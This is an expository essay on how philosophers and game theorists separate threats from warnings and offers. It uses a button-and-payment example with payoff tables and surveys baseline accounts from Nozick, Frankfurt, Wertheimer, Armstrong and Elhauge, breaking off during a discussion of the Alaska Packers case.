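# When a demand counts as a threat: baselines, warnings, offers and unconditional commitments

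## What has to be settled before a demand counts as a threat

A demand is a statement that some harm will follow unless the target pays or complies. Kidnappers, creditors, trade unions and governments all make demands. Many targets would like to refuse threats and otherwise bargain as usual, since a target known for giving in attracts more threats. To follow that rule, a target must be able to tell a threat from a warning or an ordinary offer, which is hard. Most philosophers and game theorists who have tried to distinguish them compare the target's situation after the demand with some other outcome, called the baseline, but they disagree about which outcome to use.

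Tobias Baumann gives a simple example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and every dollar matters equally to them. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Alice first decides whether to make a demand and how much to ask for, then Bob pays or refuses, and finally Alice either presses the button or doesn't.

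The economist Daniel Ellsberg had drawn the general picture in a lecture of March 1959, which the research organisation RAND later reprinted as *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968). The victim can comply or resist, the threatener can accept the result or punish, and that makes four outcomes. With Baumann's figures they leave the two with these holdings:

| | Alice accepts | Alice presses the button |
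|---|---|---|
| Bob complies | Alice $11,000, Bob $9,000 | Alice $10,500, Bob $0 |
| Bob resists | Alice $10,000, Bob $10,000 | Alice $9,500, Bob $0 |

In the bottom row, Bob has already refused, so pressing the button would cost Alice $500 and gain her nothing. This gives him some reason to doubt that she will do it. Ellsberg thought that most threats have this built-in implausibility, and he listed four ways to overcome it. The threatener can commit herself irrevocably to carrying out the threat, stake something that she loses if she backs down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational for her, or be irrational or seem so.

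She doesn't have to make Bob certain that she will press. Paying costs him $1,000, while refusing costs him $10,000 times the chance that she presses, so he does better to pay once he puts that chance above 10%. Ellsberg called this threshold the victim's "critical risk". He used the idea again in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), a draft paper on why American pressure had moved the Soviet Union over Cuba in 1962 and then failed against North Vietnam. He judged that North Vietnam had to be much surer of punishment than the Soviet Union did before it would yield, and that it was much less sure.

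The two-by-two picture starts once Alice has spoken, so it leaves out why she spoke and what she would have done with the button if she had kept quiet. Disputes about what counts as a threat are mostly about those two things.

### Three versions of Alice's demand

Three cases keep Baumann's numbers as far as possible and vary only what lies behind the demand.

In case 1, Alice is a responsive threatener. She makes the demand only if she expects Bob to pay, and once she has made it, she has bound herself to press the button if he doesn't.

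In case 2 she is an unconditional committer. She makes the same demand and destroys the money if Bob does not pay, and she would have done so whatever his policy was. For example, she might have built a machine that sends the demand to whoever owns the money, without predicting how they will respond.

Case 3 involves independent harm. Destroying Bob's money now earns Alice $800 after the cost of pressing the button, perhaps because he is a competitor. She would press it even if she had never thought of asking for money. She will leave it alone if Bob pays her $1,000.

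The table gives gains and losses measured from the starting point of $10,000 each.

| | Bob pays | Bob refuses a demand that Alice has made | Alice knows beforehand that Bob refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: responsive threatener | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | No demand: Alice $0, Bob $0 |
| Case 2: unconditional committer | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 | Alice −$500, Bob −$10,000 |
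| Case 3: independent harm | Alice +$1,000, Bob −$1,000 | Alice +$800, Bob −$10,000 | Alice +$800, Bob −$10,000 |

In every case, Bob loses $1,000 if he pays and $10,000 if he refuses, so he cannot use his own payoffs to tell the cases apart. Alice's payoffs help a little. When the harm is independent, she gains $800 if Bob refuses and only $200 more if he pays, so she needs none of Ellsberg's techniques to be believable. Any price between $800 and $10,000 would leave both of them better off than no deal, as in the sale of a used car. But the responsive threatener and the unconditional committer have identical payoffs whether Bob pays or refuses. They differ only in how they treat a Bob who they know would refuse.

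Baumann points out more broadly that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade. Compared with the worst outcome, in which Alice presses the button, a payment leaves both sides better off, and they are in effect haggling over how to split the gain.

When the maker of a statement bears a loss is a useful clue to whether it is a threat or a promise, though it can't fully explain the difference. Branislav Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible commitments* say that a threat brings its maker a loss when it fails, and a promise does so when it succeeds. By that measure, Alice is making a threat in the first two cases, where refusal costs her $500. The third case looks like a promise, because refusal costs her nothing, while payment obliges her to give up an $800 gain. But a robber who enjoys hurting people also gives something up, the pleasure of hurting his victim,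 when the victim hands over the wallet, and nobody would call his demand a promise.

### Three meanings of "unconditional"

The word "unconditional" causes a good deal of trouble here, because people use it for three different facts about a demand.

Sometimes "unconditional" means that the harm comes even if Bob pays. Alice takes the $1,000 and presses the button anyway, which is the top right cell of Ellsberg's picture, so Bob ends with $0 whatever he does. Scott Anderson uses the word similarly in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, applying it to a threat whose execution does not depend on anything the threatened person does.

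"Unconditional" can also mean that the commitment does not depend on Bob's policy, and the unconditional committer is unconditional only in this sense. Alice will commit herself whether Bob is known as a payer or a refuser. The harm is still conditional, since Bob can avoid it by paying and keep his other $9,000.

It can instead mean that the harm would have happened without any demand. In this case, called independent harm, Alice wants the money destroyed for her own reasons, and the $1,000 persuades her to give that up.

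These differences matter when we ask whether Bob's $1,000 payment is like buying protection from a natural hazard. Someone who refuses threats on principle can still pay for a retaining wall under a crumbling cliff without giving in to a threat. The question doesn't arise for Bob if Alice will press the button even after he pays, because his money then buys no protection. It arises when paying averts the harm and a reputation for refusing would not have averted it. Both conditions hold when Alice's commitment doesn't depend on Bob's policy, and also when she would have destroyed the money anyway.

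Independent harm resembles the cliff more closely than the committer does. It endangers Bob's money whether or not anyone has thought of charging him to remove it, whereas the committer's button endangers him only because she has tied it to a payment. She is like the cliff in that he can't make the danger go away by being stubborn, but she set up the danger to get his money. People who think Bob should treat her as a threatener tend to stress that purpose, while people who think he should just pay stress that he can't deter her.

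### Threats, warnings and offers

The main terms can now be defined fairly exactly. The baseline is the outcome to which we compare the target's situation after the demand. A threat is a demand that makes non-compliance worse for the target than the baseline. An offer adds an option that is better for the target than the baseline and makes no option worse. A warning reports a harm that would happen even if nobody were trying to influence the target, whether or not the speaker would cause it.

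"Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a drug company with the only cure, so wording alone doesn't separate threats from offers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* splits a proposal into two halves, takes the one with the outcome the target likes less, and compares it with the baseline of what normally happens. A robber's proposal amounts to "if you keep your valuables I will hurt you" and "if you hand them over I will not". People who keep their valuables normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's proposal amounts to "if you pay you get the holiday" and "if you don't, you don't". This is only an offer, because people who don't pay for holidays normally don't get them.

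Whichever baseline we use, the worse outcome for Bob is that he doesn't pay and has nothing left. Alice's demand is a threat if the baseline is that he keeps his $10,000. But if she would otherwise have destroyed the money unprompted, the same words are an offer, because refusing makes him no worse off and paying leaves him $9,000 better off.

In *Extortion and trade negotiations*, the AI-safety researcher Stuart Armstrong states the comparison as a list of conditions on payoffs, calling the baseline the "default". Surrender must be the best outcome for the threatener and worse than the default for the victim. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the threatener than either backing down or the default. For the situation to be extortion, carrying out the threat must also leave the victim worse off than the default.

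The responsive threatener meets every condition if the default is that nothing happens. Surrender brings her $1,000 and costs Bob $1,000, while pressing the button costs her $500 and Bob $10,000. For independent harm, the natural default is that Alice presses the button and gains $800, so only the first condition is met. Surrender is still her best outcome, but it leaves Bob better off than the default would, and carrying out the "threat" is the default.

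The unconditional committer is harder to classify. If the default is that the money is left untouched, she meets the conditions just as the responsive threatener does. But she was always going to make this demand and act on it. If her standing commitment counts as part of what would have happened anyway, the demand belongs in the default, and Bob's payment improves on that default. Armstrong's conditions don't settle which reading is right, since they take the default as given. He makes the same point about real disputes. In the Cuban missile crisis, the American default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet default was that countries may station missiles on their allies' territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion had already distinguished what one would predict from what ought to happen, and those two can also differ.

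Warnings raise the same issue in a milder form. In Anderson's example, N plans, for his own reasons, to beat up M if M does a certain thing, and L finds out and tells M. L's report may put heavy pressure on M and may also be a great favour. It is a warning because the situation it describes exists independently of L, whereas a threat creates the situation it describes. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) uses prompts that give language models a similar distinction. The prompts label "Give me the keys, or I'll burn all my money!" a coercive threat, but not a remark that the speaker's mail is on fire.

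Warnings are easy to distinguish from threats when the harm would come from a third party or a fire. Alice's case is harder because she would cause the harm she is reporting. If she stands to gain $800 by pressing the button and tells Bob only that she will press it at noon, she is warning him. If she adds that $1,000 would change her mind, whether she is making a threat or giving a warning plus an offer again depends on the baseline.

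### Acts and policies

So far Bob has been choosing an act, his response to the demand in front of him. He can also choose a policy, a rule set beforehand for which demands he will pay. A policy resembles what Jason Collins's course notes *Strategic moves and commitment* call a conditional move, in which a player specifies how he will respond to each move of the other side.

As an act, paying is better in all three cases as long as Alice is sure to press the button. It saves Bob $9,000. As a policy, refusing beats paying against the responsive threatener, because a Bob whom she knows to be a refuser never hears from her and loses nothing, while a known payer loses $1,000. Against the unconditional committer and against independent harm, the refuser loses $10,000 and the payer $1,000, so act and policy point the same way. (One proposal, the policy test, sorts demands by precisely this comparison.)

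The advantage of refusing depends on Alice reading Bob correctly. Suppose she always recognises a payer but sometimes mistakes a refuser for one. A refuser then loses $10,000 whenever she makes that mistake, while a payer loses $1,000 every time, so refusing is the better policy only if she misreads refusers less than 10% of the time. Bob's critical risk is also 10%, because both calculations compare a sure loss of $1,000 with a chance of losing $10,000.

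Whether a demand counts as a threat also depends on whose policy comes first. Baumann considers two agents who can read each other's source code and so predict each other perfectly. The target might refuse, and the threatener might foresee this and give up. Baumann finds it equally plausible that the threatener verifiably commits to carrying out the threat, and that the target foresees this and gives in. He sees no obvious solution even in this idealised setting.

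If Bob skipped the classification and refused every proposal of the form "pay, or you will like what follows less", he would be safe from responsive threateners who could read him, but he would be unable to buy bread or hold a job. A baker proposes to keep the loaf unless Bob pays, and an employer proposes to stop his wages unless he turns up. Armstrong describes trade negotiations as repeated threats from both sides to walk away, and someone who refused all of those would have no trading partners left.

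Paying everyone has the opposite fault, because it encourages more demands. Baumann observes that giving in to extortion gives other people a reason to extort you, so a $10,000 demand may really cost you far more, whereas a successful bargain gives other people a reason to trade with you. He thinks governments do better never to pay ransom, because payment invites the next kidnapping and strengthens the kidnappers. By his account, the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay, and only the United States and Britain have kept to it. A government with such a policy still has to decide which payments it covers. Money for a hostage-taker is clearly ransom, but a fee to a private hospital that will not operate without a deposit presumably is not, even though someone may die in either case if nobody pays.

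## Measuring a demand against what would normally or rightly happen

A private hospital that turns a patient away leaves him as ill as when he arrived, while a kidnapper creates the danger he charges to remove. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" turned such comparisons into a test, and most later accounts are either applications or criticisms of it.

Nozick wanted to say exactly when one person, P, coerces another, Q, into not doing some action A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simplified version of his conditions, all of which must hold:

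1. P aims to keep Q from doing A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, P will respond to A with a consequence that makes A less desirable to Q than not doing A.
4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q holds back partly to make the consequence less likely.

In Alice's demand for $1,000, A is Bob keeping the money, and the consequence is that he loses everything. If Bob refuses, the fifth condition fails and Alice has not coerced him, although she may well have threatened him. Bob has to know whether he faces a threat before he decides what to do, so he needs only the part of the account about threats.

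A university course handout, *Coercion: Nozick* (2026), shows how Nozick reached his conditions for P coercing Q by amending an earlier definition. If P says "one more step and you're dead", Q might take it as a warning about a loose rock overhead and stand still out of caution. P meant to coerce Q but didn't, so Nozick requires that Q recognise the threat as a threat. Q might also give in only because refusing would upset P, so Nozick requires that Q's reason be the threatened consequence itself.

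Nozick also noticed that a threatener might not want the threat to succeed. Suppose a robber will shoot his victim for refusing to hand over money, but has bet a friend that the victim will refuse. The robber hopes for a refusal, but a victim who hands over the money has still been robbed. Nozick therefore replaced the requirement about P's aim with a weaker one, that part of P's reason for deciding on the consequence must be that it makes A worse for Q.

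This condition about motive also separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer tells his staff that he will close the factory if they vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open and has committed himself to closing in order to sway the vote, but warning them if he would close after a union win anyway and only wants them to know. The case is disputed when he would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing votes. Nozick would call this a warning, because that hope is the employer's reason for the announcement, not for the closure.

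By the same reasoning, Alice lacks a threatening motive only when the harm is independent, because she then has $800 worth of other reasons to press the button. The unconditional committer still ties the button to non-payment to make non-payment worse. Motive is only one of the two parts of Nozick's account, and the other requires a baseline.

### Two senses of "expected"

A baker who refuses bread to people who don't pay makes keeping their money less attractive, as a threat would. Nozick explained why the baker isn't threatening anyone by taking as his baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events", in which people who don't pay get no bread.

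"Expected" can mean predicted, as when we expect rain from a dark sky, or required, as when we expect guests to wipe their feet. The predicted baseline is what would ordinarily have happened, and the moral baseline is what would have happened if P had done what P ought to do. In a street robbery the two baselines are the same, because people who keep their wallets usually go unharmed and ought to. Nozick described two cases in which the baselines differ.

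In one case, a slave-owner beats his slave every morning for reasons unrelated to the slave's behaviour. One day he says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave now performs a certain task. In the other case, a drug supplier normally sells an addict a dose for $20, but today he will supply it only if the addict beats someone up. In Nozick's wording, quoted in *Coercive Offers* (Stevens, 1988), the addict does this instead of paying the $20. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) retells the story so that the addict must pay the usual price and also perform a disagreeable task. In both versions, an addict who refuses gets no drugs.

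| | If the recipient refuses | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave | The owner beats him | The owner beats him: offer | The owner does not beat him: threat |
| Addict | He gets no drugs | He gets drugs for $20: threat | The supplier sells no drugs: offer |

Most people would say that both proposals are threats, yet no single baseline gives that result. Nozick's solution was to use whichever course of events the recipient would prefer as the baseline when the predicted and morally required courses differ. The moral baseline therefore applies to the slave, who would rather not be beaten, and the predicted baseline applies to the addict, who would rather buy his dose for $20.

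Assuming that people prefer whatever leaves them better off, Nozick's rule always selects the higher of the two baselines. Refusing is worse than the higher baseline whenever it is worse than either one, so the rule counts a proposal as a threat if it is a threat on either baseline. This is why the rule gets both of these cases right, and also why it counts so many proposals as threats. If a neighbour has cleared snow from your path for free for years and now asks for $10 to continue, his request counts as a threat because you would prefer the free service you had come to predict.

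The rule can also make the classification depend on wishes that have little to do with the proposal. If a second addict wants to quit and would rather the supplier sold him nothing, the moral baseline applies and the same words from the supplier are an offer. Michael Gorr accepted that preferences matter but asked why they should count only when the two baselines diverge. He would let them decide every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people can want others to do or refrain from almost anything, so it is hard to say which wishes should count. If any wish could set the baseline, a seller's price would be a threat whenever the buyer wanted a lower one.

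### The merchant who raises his prices

Customers expect their butcher to charge roughly what he charged last week. If he raises his prices, a customer who won't pay goes without meat she could have had at the old price. Judged against the predicted baseline, he has threatened her. Harry Frankfurt thought this absurd. In his 1973 essay "Coercion and Moral Responsibility", he proposed comparing the announced intervention with what would have happened if the speaker had not intervened at all. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a handout from the same course, calls this the subtraction baseline. Without the butcher, the customer could not buy meat from him at any price, so he has only made her a worse offer than before.

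Subtraction works well when the speaker would have to do something harmful to carry out what he says, but badly when his intervention would be a benefit. Stevens gives the example of a parent who tells a child that there will be no pocket money if he goes on misbehaving. The parent's intervention would be to pay, and without it the child has no money, so under subtraction the statement counts as an offer, though it is recognisably a threat. A magistrate who says that he will not fine an offender who pleads guilty raises the opposite problem. His intervention would be the fine, and without it the offender pays nothing, so under subtraction the statement counts as a threat, even if the fine was coming anyway and the magistrate is being lenient.

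Frankfurt tried to deal with withheld benefits by adding three conditions. Refusing someone a benefit unless he meets a demand is a threat if he can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, he needs it to avoid a serious decline in his welfare, and the demand is unfair or improper. The drug supplier is then making a threat if the addict depends on him, because it is improper to demand that the addict beat someone up. Stevens accepts the condition about getting the benefit elsewhere but doubts the other two. If P owes Q a million dollars and will repay it only in return for a favour, P is threatening to keep the money even if Q can live comfortably without it. And an employer who tells an embezzler to stop stealing or lose her job is demanding nothing unfair, yet he is threatening to dismiss her.

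The unfair-price condition also makes a seemingly non-moral test depend on morality. Zimmerman, who wanted a non-moral test, borrows a counterexample from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A donor tells a college that he will stop his yearly gifts unless it admits more women. He owes the college nothing and his cause is just, but he is still making a threat.

Stevens's own test takes away the proposal and leaves the speaker's other plans in place. He compares four things: how well Q does by complying and by refusing, each with the proposal and without it. A threat makes refusing worse than it would have been and leaves complying as it was. An offer makes one option better and leaves the other as it was. With Alice's numbers, Bob's gains and losses are these:

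| | Pays after the demand | Refuses after the demand | Pays although nobody asked | Doesn't pay, and nobody asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: responsive threatener | −$1,000 | −$10,000 | −$1,000 | $0 |
| Case 3: independent harm | −$1,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |

The responsive threatener makes refusal $10,000 worse and leaves payment unchanged, which is a threat. When the harm is independent, the proposal makes payment $9,000 better and leaves refusal unchanged, which is an offer. Frankfurt's subtraction classifies the second proposal as a threat, because without Alice's intervention nobody would press the button and Bob would keep his money. Like the magistrate, Alice is threatening a harm that she would have caused anyway.

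Stevens's test implies that the butcher's price rise is partly a threat if customers have nowhere else to go, and Stevens concedes that Frankfurt's verdict on it seems correct. Asking whether the customer could buy elsewhere, as Zimmerman also suggests, removes the problem in a competitive market but not where there is only one butcher.

### Coercive offers and wages

The same questions come up over wages. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that a worker who must take a poor job or starve still chooses voluntarily if everyone else acted within their rights. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson thought that people without capital had no real choice about selling their labour, and so were coerced.

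Zimmerman objects that, on Nozick's answer, we can't tell whether a wage bargain is coercive until we know whether capitalist property is just, and once we know that, the question of coercion no longer matters. He therefore uses a predicted baseline throughout. The slave-owner's proposal is an offer, since the slave was going to be beaten anyway, but it is a coercive one. Zimmerman calls an offer coercive if Q would strongly prefer to have started from another feasible situation and P is actively preventing Q from being in it. The slave would rather be free, and the owner keeps him from freeing himself.

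The case of two factory owners on an island shows what the requirement of active prevention adds. Owner A kidnaps a man, leaves him on the beach, and the next day offers him a terrible job when his only alternative is starving. Owner B, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, reaches the man first and offers him an equally terrible job. Both exploit him, but only A coerces him, because only A has kept him from the better jobs on the mainland. Similarly, Zimmerman is inclined to think that a dealer who corners the market in penicillin and then charges an outrageous price coerces his customers, while a dealer who charges that price after an accident destroys everyone else's stock only exploits them.

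Zimmerman's account separates coercion from threats, so it is less useful to someone whose rule is to refuse threats. But it considers how Q came to be in such a weak position, which a simple prediction leaves out. Zimmerman illustrates this with two prosecutors who have different intentions. The first charges a man with heroin trafficking because he has a strong case, and only later thinks of offering a lighter charge in return for information. The second has a weak case and brings the heavy charge to frighten the man into a plea bargain. Zimmerman finds only the second offer coercive. The first prosecutor resembles an Alice who wants Bob's money destroyed for her own reasons and later thinks of selling him a reprieve.

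Yet if Zimmerman required such an intention in every case, his account of the slave could fail, because the owner's daily beatings had no connection with the task he later proposed. Zimmerman leaves open whether the intention matters in all cases or only in some.

An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper supplied a pair of cases that is harder for anyone who wants to avoid moral terms. In the first, P steals a car that Q needs for work and offers to return it if Q does an unpleasant job. In the second, Q had stolen the car from P years earlier, and P takes it back before making the same offer. In both, P has removed Q from a situation that Q strongly preferred. The only important difference is who owns the car. Zimmerman isn't sure about the second case and suggests that a good theory may have to override a few intuitions.

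### Whether the baseline has to be moral

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) gave the best-known defence of a moral baseline. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, adapts two of his examples. A private pharmacist sells a patient urgently needed medicine for a reasonable $50. A public pharmacist, whose job is to dispense it free, demands a $50 bribe. Both in effect say "no money, no medicine", and both patients pay, but only the second could fairly ask for his money back, because he already had a right to the medicine. If the corrupt pharmacist has taken bribes from everyone for years, the predicted baseline doesn't distinguish the two cases, since patients who don't pay him normally get nothing.

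Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Wertheimer's full theory has two conditions. The proposal must be wrongful, and the victim must be morally entitled to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers does not entitle him to kill, but a threat to cut off his arm may entitle him to damage a car. The second condition matters when we decide whether to excuse someone who gave in. It makes little difference in Bob's case, because he is entitled to hand over his own $1,000 anyway.

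Wertheimer did not claim that the moral baseline was always the right one. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), another of the course handouts, describes three baselines he distinguished: what would predictably happen, what the recipient has a right to, and how the recipient experiences the proposal. Suppose a passer-by will rescue a drowning man only for $10,000. This is an offer when measured against what would predictably happen, because the man would otherwise drown, but a threat when measured against his rights if the passer-by has a duty to rescue him for free. Wertheimer thought the choice of baseline should depend on why we are asking. A court deciding whether to enforce the man's promise to pay may need a different baseline from someone deciding whether he was responsible for making it.

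Stevens raises an objection to moral baselines that bears directly on the refusal of threats. A blackmailer may threaten to tell the press about an affair, which he presumably shouldn't do, or to tell the police about a crime, which he presumably should. We call both threats without first working out his duties. Some defenders of moral baselines reply by adding a second kind of wrong. Reporting the crime may be legitimate, but using the prospect of a report to press an unrelated demand is not. This preserves the verdict that both are threats, but the verdict now depends on the link between act and demand rather than on a comparison with what the victim has a right to.

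People also disagree about which definition fits ordinary usage. Those who favour a moral definition point out that "sleep with me or I'll fire you" is coercive, while "do your job or I'll fire you" is not. Their opponents point to a police officer who says "drop the gun or I'll shoot", which seems both coercive and entirely proper. They also object that a moral definition reverses the explanation, making an act coercive because it is wrong, when we wanted to say it was wrong because it was coercive. But they generally admit that their own definitions aren't enough to determine when pressure cancels consent or excuses wrongdoing.

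Garnett answers that "coercion" covers two concepts. One is a wrong done to somebody, and he accepts a moral definition of it. The other is subjection to another person's will, which is something bad in a person's life. He illustrates it with a woman who will leave her devoted partner unless he cuts ties with his religious community. She has every right to leave, so she doesn't coerce him in the first sense, but many people think that she does in some sense. Garnett seems right about the word, and his distinction weakens the case for expecting one baseline to serve every purpose. Bob has yet another purpose, which is to know which demands he can discourage or safely refuse, and he can't work that out from whether a demand violates a right or subjects him to Alice's will.

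An account of coercion that avoids moral terms still needs a carefully chosen baseline. In 1923 the legal scholar Robert Hale argued that property is coercive because the state enforces an owner's right to exclude everyone else. *Are Markets Coercive?*, published online in *Politics, Philosophy & Economics* in May 2026, accuses Hale of "baseline nihilism". Every system of rights restricts somebody compared with some other possible system, so if any alternative can serve as the baseline, all systems are equally coercive, and a person who keeps both kidneys coerces the patient who needs one. The article proposes identifying coercion without moral terms and then judging its seriousness by how important the lost options are, what alternatives remain and how directly one person controls another. That may well be the better way to criticise a labour market, but it is less useful to a target with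 a rule against giving in to threats. He must either comply or refuse, and judgements of degree don't tell him where to draw the line.

### Armstrong's game tree

Stuart Armstrong's conditions for extortion, which the first section introduced in words, belong to a small game tree that makes the role of the baseline easy to see. The moves are those of Baumann's button example, and the tree labels where they can end: the default (Def), Bob's surrender (Sur), and, if he resists, the threat carried out (C) or dropped (¬C). Writing A for Alice's payoff and B for Bob's, the conditions are:

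- A(Sur) is greater than A(Def), A(C) and A(¬C).
- A(C) < A(¬C) and A(C) < A(Def).
- B(Sur) < B(Def).
- B(C) < B(Def).

The last inequality separates extortion from hard bargaining. A trader who carries out a threat to walk away leaves the other side no worse off than the default, which is having no deal.

The responsive threatener meets all of these conditions, while independent harm meets only the first if the default is that Alice presses the button. If the default is instead that she leaves Bob's money alone, as she presumably ought to, both of Bob's inequalities hold. Alice's second line still fails, because carrying out the threat earns her $800 and backing down earns her nothing. Armstrong requires a threat to be costly to carry out, so his conditions don't count her as an extorter under either default. Under a definition that used only Bob's inequalities, her demand would be a threat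 on the moral baseline.

Real disputes are often about what the default is. When management wants to cut pay, the union can say that the default is decent pay, because the company has always paid decently. Management can answer that the default is a profitable company, which in a shrinking industry means lower pay. Each side can then accuse the other of making threats. If they outline a deal after some weeks and one side then backs out, it is unclear whether the outline had become the new default.

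Armstrong's other examples show that predictions don't always help. Once American ships had blockaded Cuba in 1962 and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and practically nothing counts as extortion compared with that. If one trader has all the water and another has all the food, both will die without a deal, but their deaths are an odd default because neither would let that happen. A photographer who sells an adulterous couple pictures of themselves is a blackmailer if he followed them, but perhaps not if they wandered into a shot of something else. Armstrong also asks about a photographer who works near popular meeting places without meaning to catch anyone, but who would have gone out of business anywhere else.

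He concludes that extortion is clearest when someone has also broken a norm or a trust. He also suggests that agreeing on a default matters more than finding exactly the right one, because people can adjust once they know what it is. This is plausible for a union and an employer who will bargain again next year. It offers Bob less reassurance, because an agreed default can favour whoever established it.

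### The three cases on each baseline

Applying the moral baseline also requires knowing whether Alice has any right to do what she says she will do. Destroying Bob's savings is presumably wrong. But suppose the "button" instead opens a shop across the road that would lawfully put him out of business, with the same payoffs. If Bob has no right to be free of competition, his ruin leaves him no worse off than he is entitled to be.

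| | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline, if Alice has no right to ruin him | Moral baseline, if she has that right | Frankfurt's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: responsive threatener | Threat | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Case 2: unconditional committer | Threat before the commitment, offer after it | Threat | Offer | Threat |
| Case 3: independent harm | Offer | Threat | Offer | Threat |

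The moral baseline classifies all three cases the same way, whether or not Alice has the right to ruin Bob, because it depends on what she may do to him and the cases differ only in why she would do it. If Bob uses this baseline to decide what to refuse, he can make two mistakes. If Alice has no right to ruin him, he refuses even when the harm is independent, and loses $10,000 instead of $1,000. If she does have the right, he pays even when she is the responsive threatener, who would never have opened the shop if she had known he would refuse. Nozick's preference rule avoids the second mistake, because it treats a demand as a threat if it is one on either baseline, but it still makes the first.

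The predicted baseline does better on cases 1 and 3 but has trouble with case 2. Suppose Alice finishes her machine on Monday and its demand reaches Bob on Tuesday. On Sunday, anyone who knew Bob and had never heard of Alice would have expected him to keep his $10,000. Compared with that prediction, refusing costs him everything, so the demand is a threat. By Tuesday morning the machine is running, and an owner who does not pay can be expected to lose everything. Compared with this new prediction, refusing leaves Bob no worse off and paying leaves him $9,000 better off, so the same demand is an offer.

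The slave's case has the same structure, because a prediction made the day before his enslavement would not include the daily beating. Lyons describes a dictator who strips his subjects of their civil rights and then returns the rights one at a time in exchange for unpleasant work. Each proposed exchange is an offer if we predict from a date after the confiscation. Zimmerman can still call such offers coercive because his test for coercion requires active prevention, which in effect reintroduces the earlier date.

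Choosing the earlier date for Alice's machine doesn't entirely solve the problem, because a prediction depends on what the predictor knows as well as when he makes it. Alice was going to build the machine whatever Bob did, so somebody who knew her well enough could have foreseen both the machine and the demand on Sunday, before she started building. For him, the demand was already part of the ordinary course of events. He could also have foreseen the responsive threatener's demand if Bob was known to pay. If the baseline included such demands, a protection racket's weekly demand for money would count as an offer.

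The obvious repair is to leave the demand out of the prediction, as Stevens's test does. The responsive threatener would have left Bob alone without the message, so the demand is a threat. For the committer, the answer depends on how she built the machine. If it destroys the money only after delivering a demand, Bob is safe without the message and the demand is a threat. If it destroys the money at noon unless $1,000 has arrived, whether or not the message got through, Bob would have been ruined without the message and the demand is an offer. Yet once he has read the message, his choice is the same with either machine. Einer Elhauge, who criticises Nozick's baselines, goes further and asks what would have happened if no threat could have been made. Scott Anderson gives up baselines and looks at the coercer's power.

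## Asking what would have happened if no threat could be made

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling separated threats from warnings by asking whether the speaker gives up any freedom of action. He wrote that a warning "does not constitute a move", while a threat commits the speaker to a strategy for a second move. Someone making a threat gives up a later choice to change what the other person chooses now, whereas someone giving a warning only passes on a fact. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* (2018), an article on the ethics of ultimatums between states, illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Martin Gunderson. A dancer tells his partner that he will step on her foot unless she keeps time with the music. This is a warning if he means he will do it by accident, and a threat if he means he will do it on purpose.

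A threat and a warning can use exactly the same words. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, gives the example "If you come any closer, I'm going to zap you", which may be a threat or may only mean that the speaker's sweater is full of static electricity. Schiller models a threat as a move that puts the hearer into a new subgame, a smaller game within the larger one, in which she decides under changed conditions. The warning doesn't change her conditions, because the static was there before the speaker mentioned it.

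Schelling also thought that a threatener says he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. This fits the responsive threatener and the unconditional committer, who would both lose $500 by pressing the button, but not the Alice who would earn $800. The political scientist Jon Hovi objected that we would then have to know a speaker's true intentions to classify what he said. *Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* replies that Schelling was describing what a speaker must communicate for a threat to work, so pretended reluctance is enough. That may answer Hovi's objection, but it doesn't help Bob much, because he needs to know what Alice would really have done.

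Gunderson's dancer is an easy case because he is clumsy whatever he says. Alice's button is harder because she always presses it deliberately.

### Elhauge's test

Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, proposes a test for deliberate harms. A threat is contrived if the speaker would not have taken the threatened action if she couldn't make a threat. If she would have taken it anyway, her statement is an uncontrived warning. The wording doesn't matter, and her purpose matters only as evidence of what she would have done. If she has no other reason to take the action, she probably wouldn't have taken it.

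Elhauge, a law professor at Harvard, designed the test for threats of lawful action that lead someone to sign or change a contract. He begins with *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico*, a 1902 American appeals court decision. Fishermen had agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents per salmon. Once in Alaska, they threatened to stop work and go home unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had invested $150,000 in a cannery and could not find replacements in time for the short season, so it agreed. The court found that the men had no valid reason to stop work, and it refused to enforce the raise.

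By stopping, the men would have lost their wages, paid their own fare home and risked a claim for damages. If they had been unable to threaten, they would presumably have fished for $50, so Elhauge classes their threat as contrived. He then supposes that another firm in Alaska had offered them $90, and that they could not have paid damages for leaving. Now they would have left if they couldn't renegotiate, and the same demand for $100 is an uncontrived warning. Leaving aside the two cents per fish, each man's pay is as follows:

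| | Keeps to the contract | Gets the raise | Stops work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other offer | $50 | $100 | Nothing, less the fare home |
| Rival firm offers $90 | $50 | $100 | $90 |

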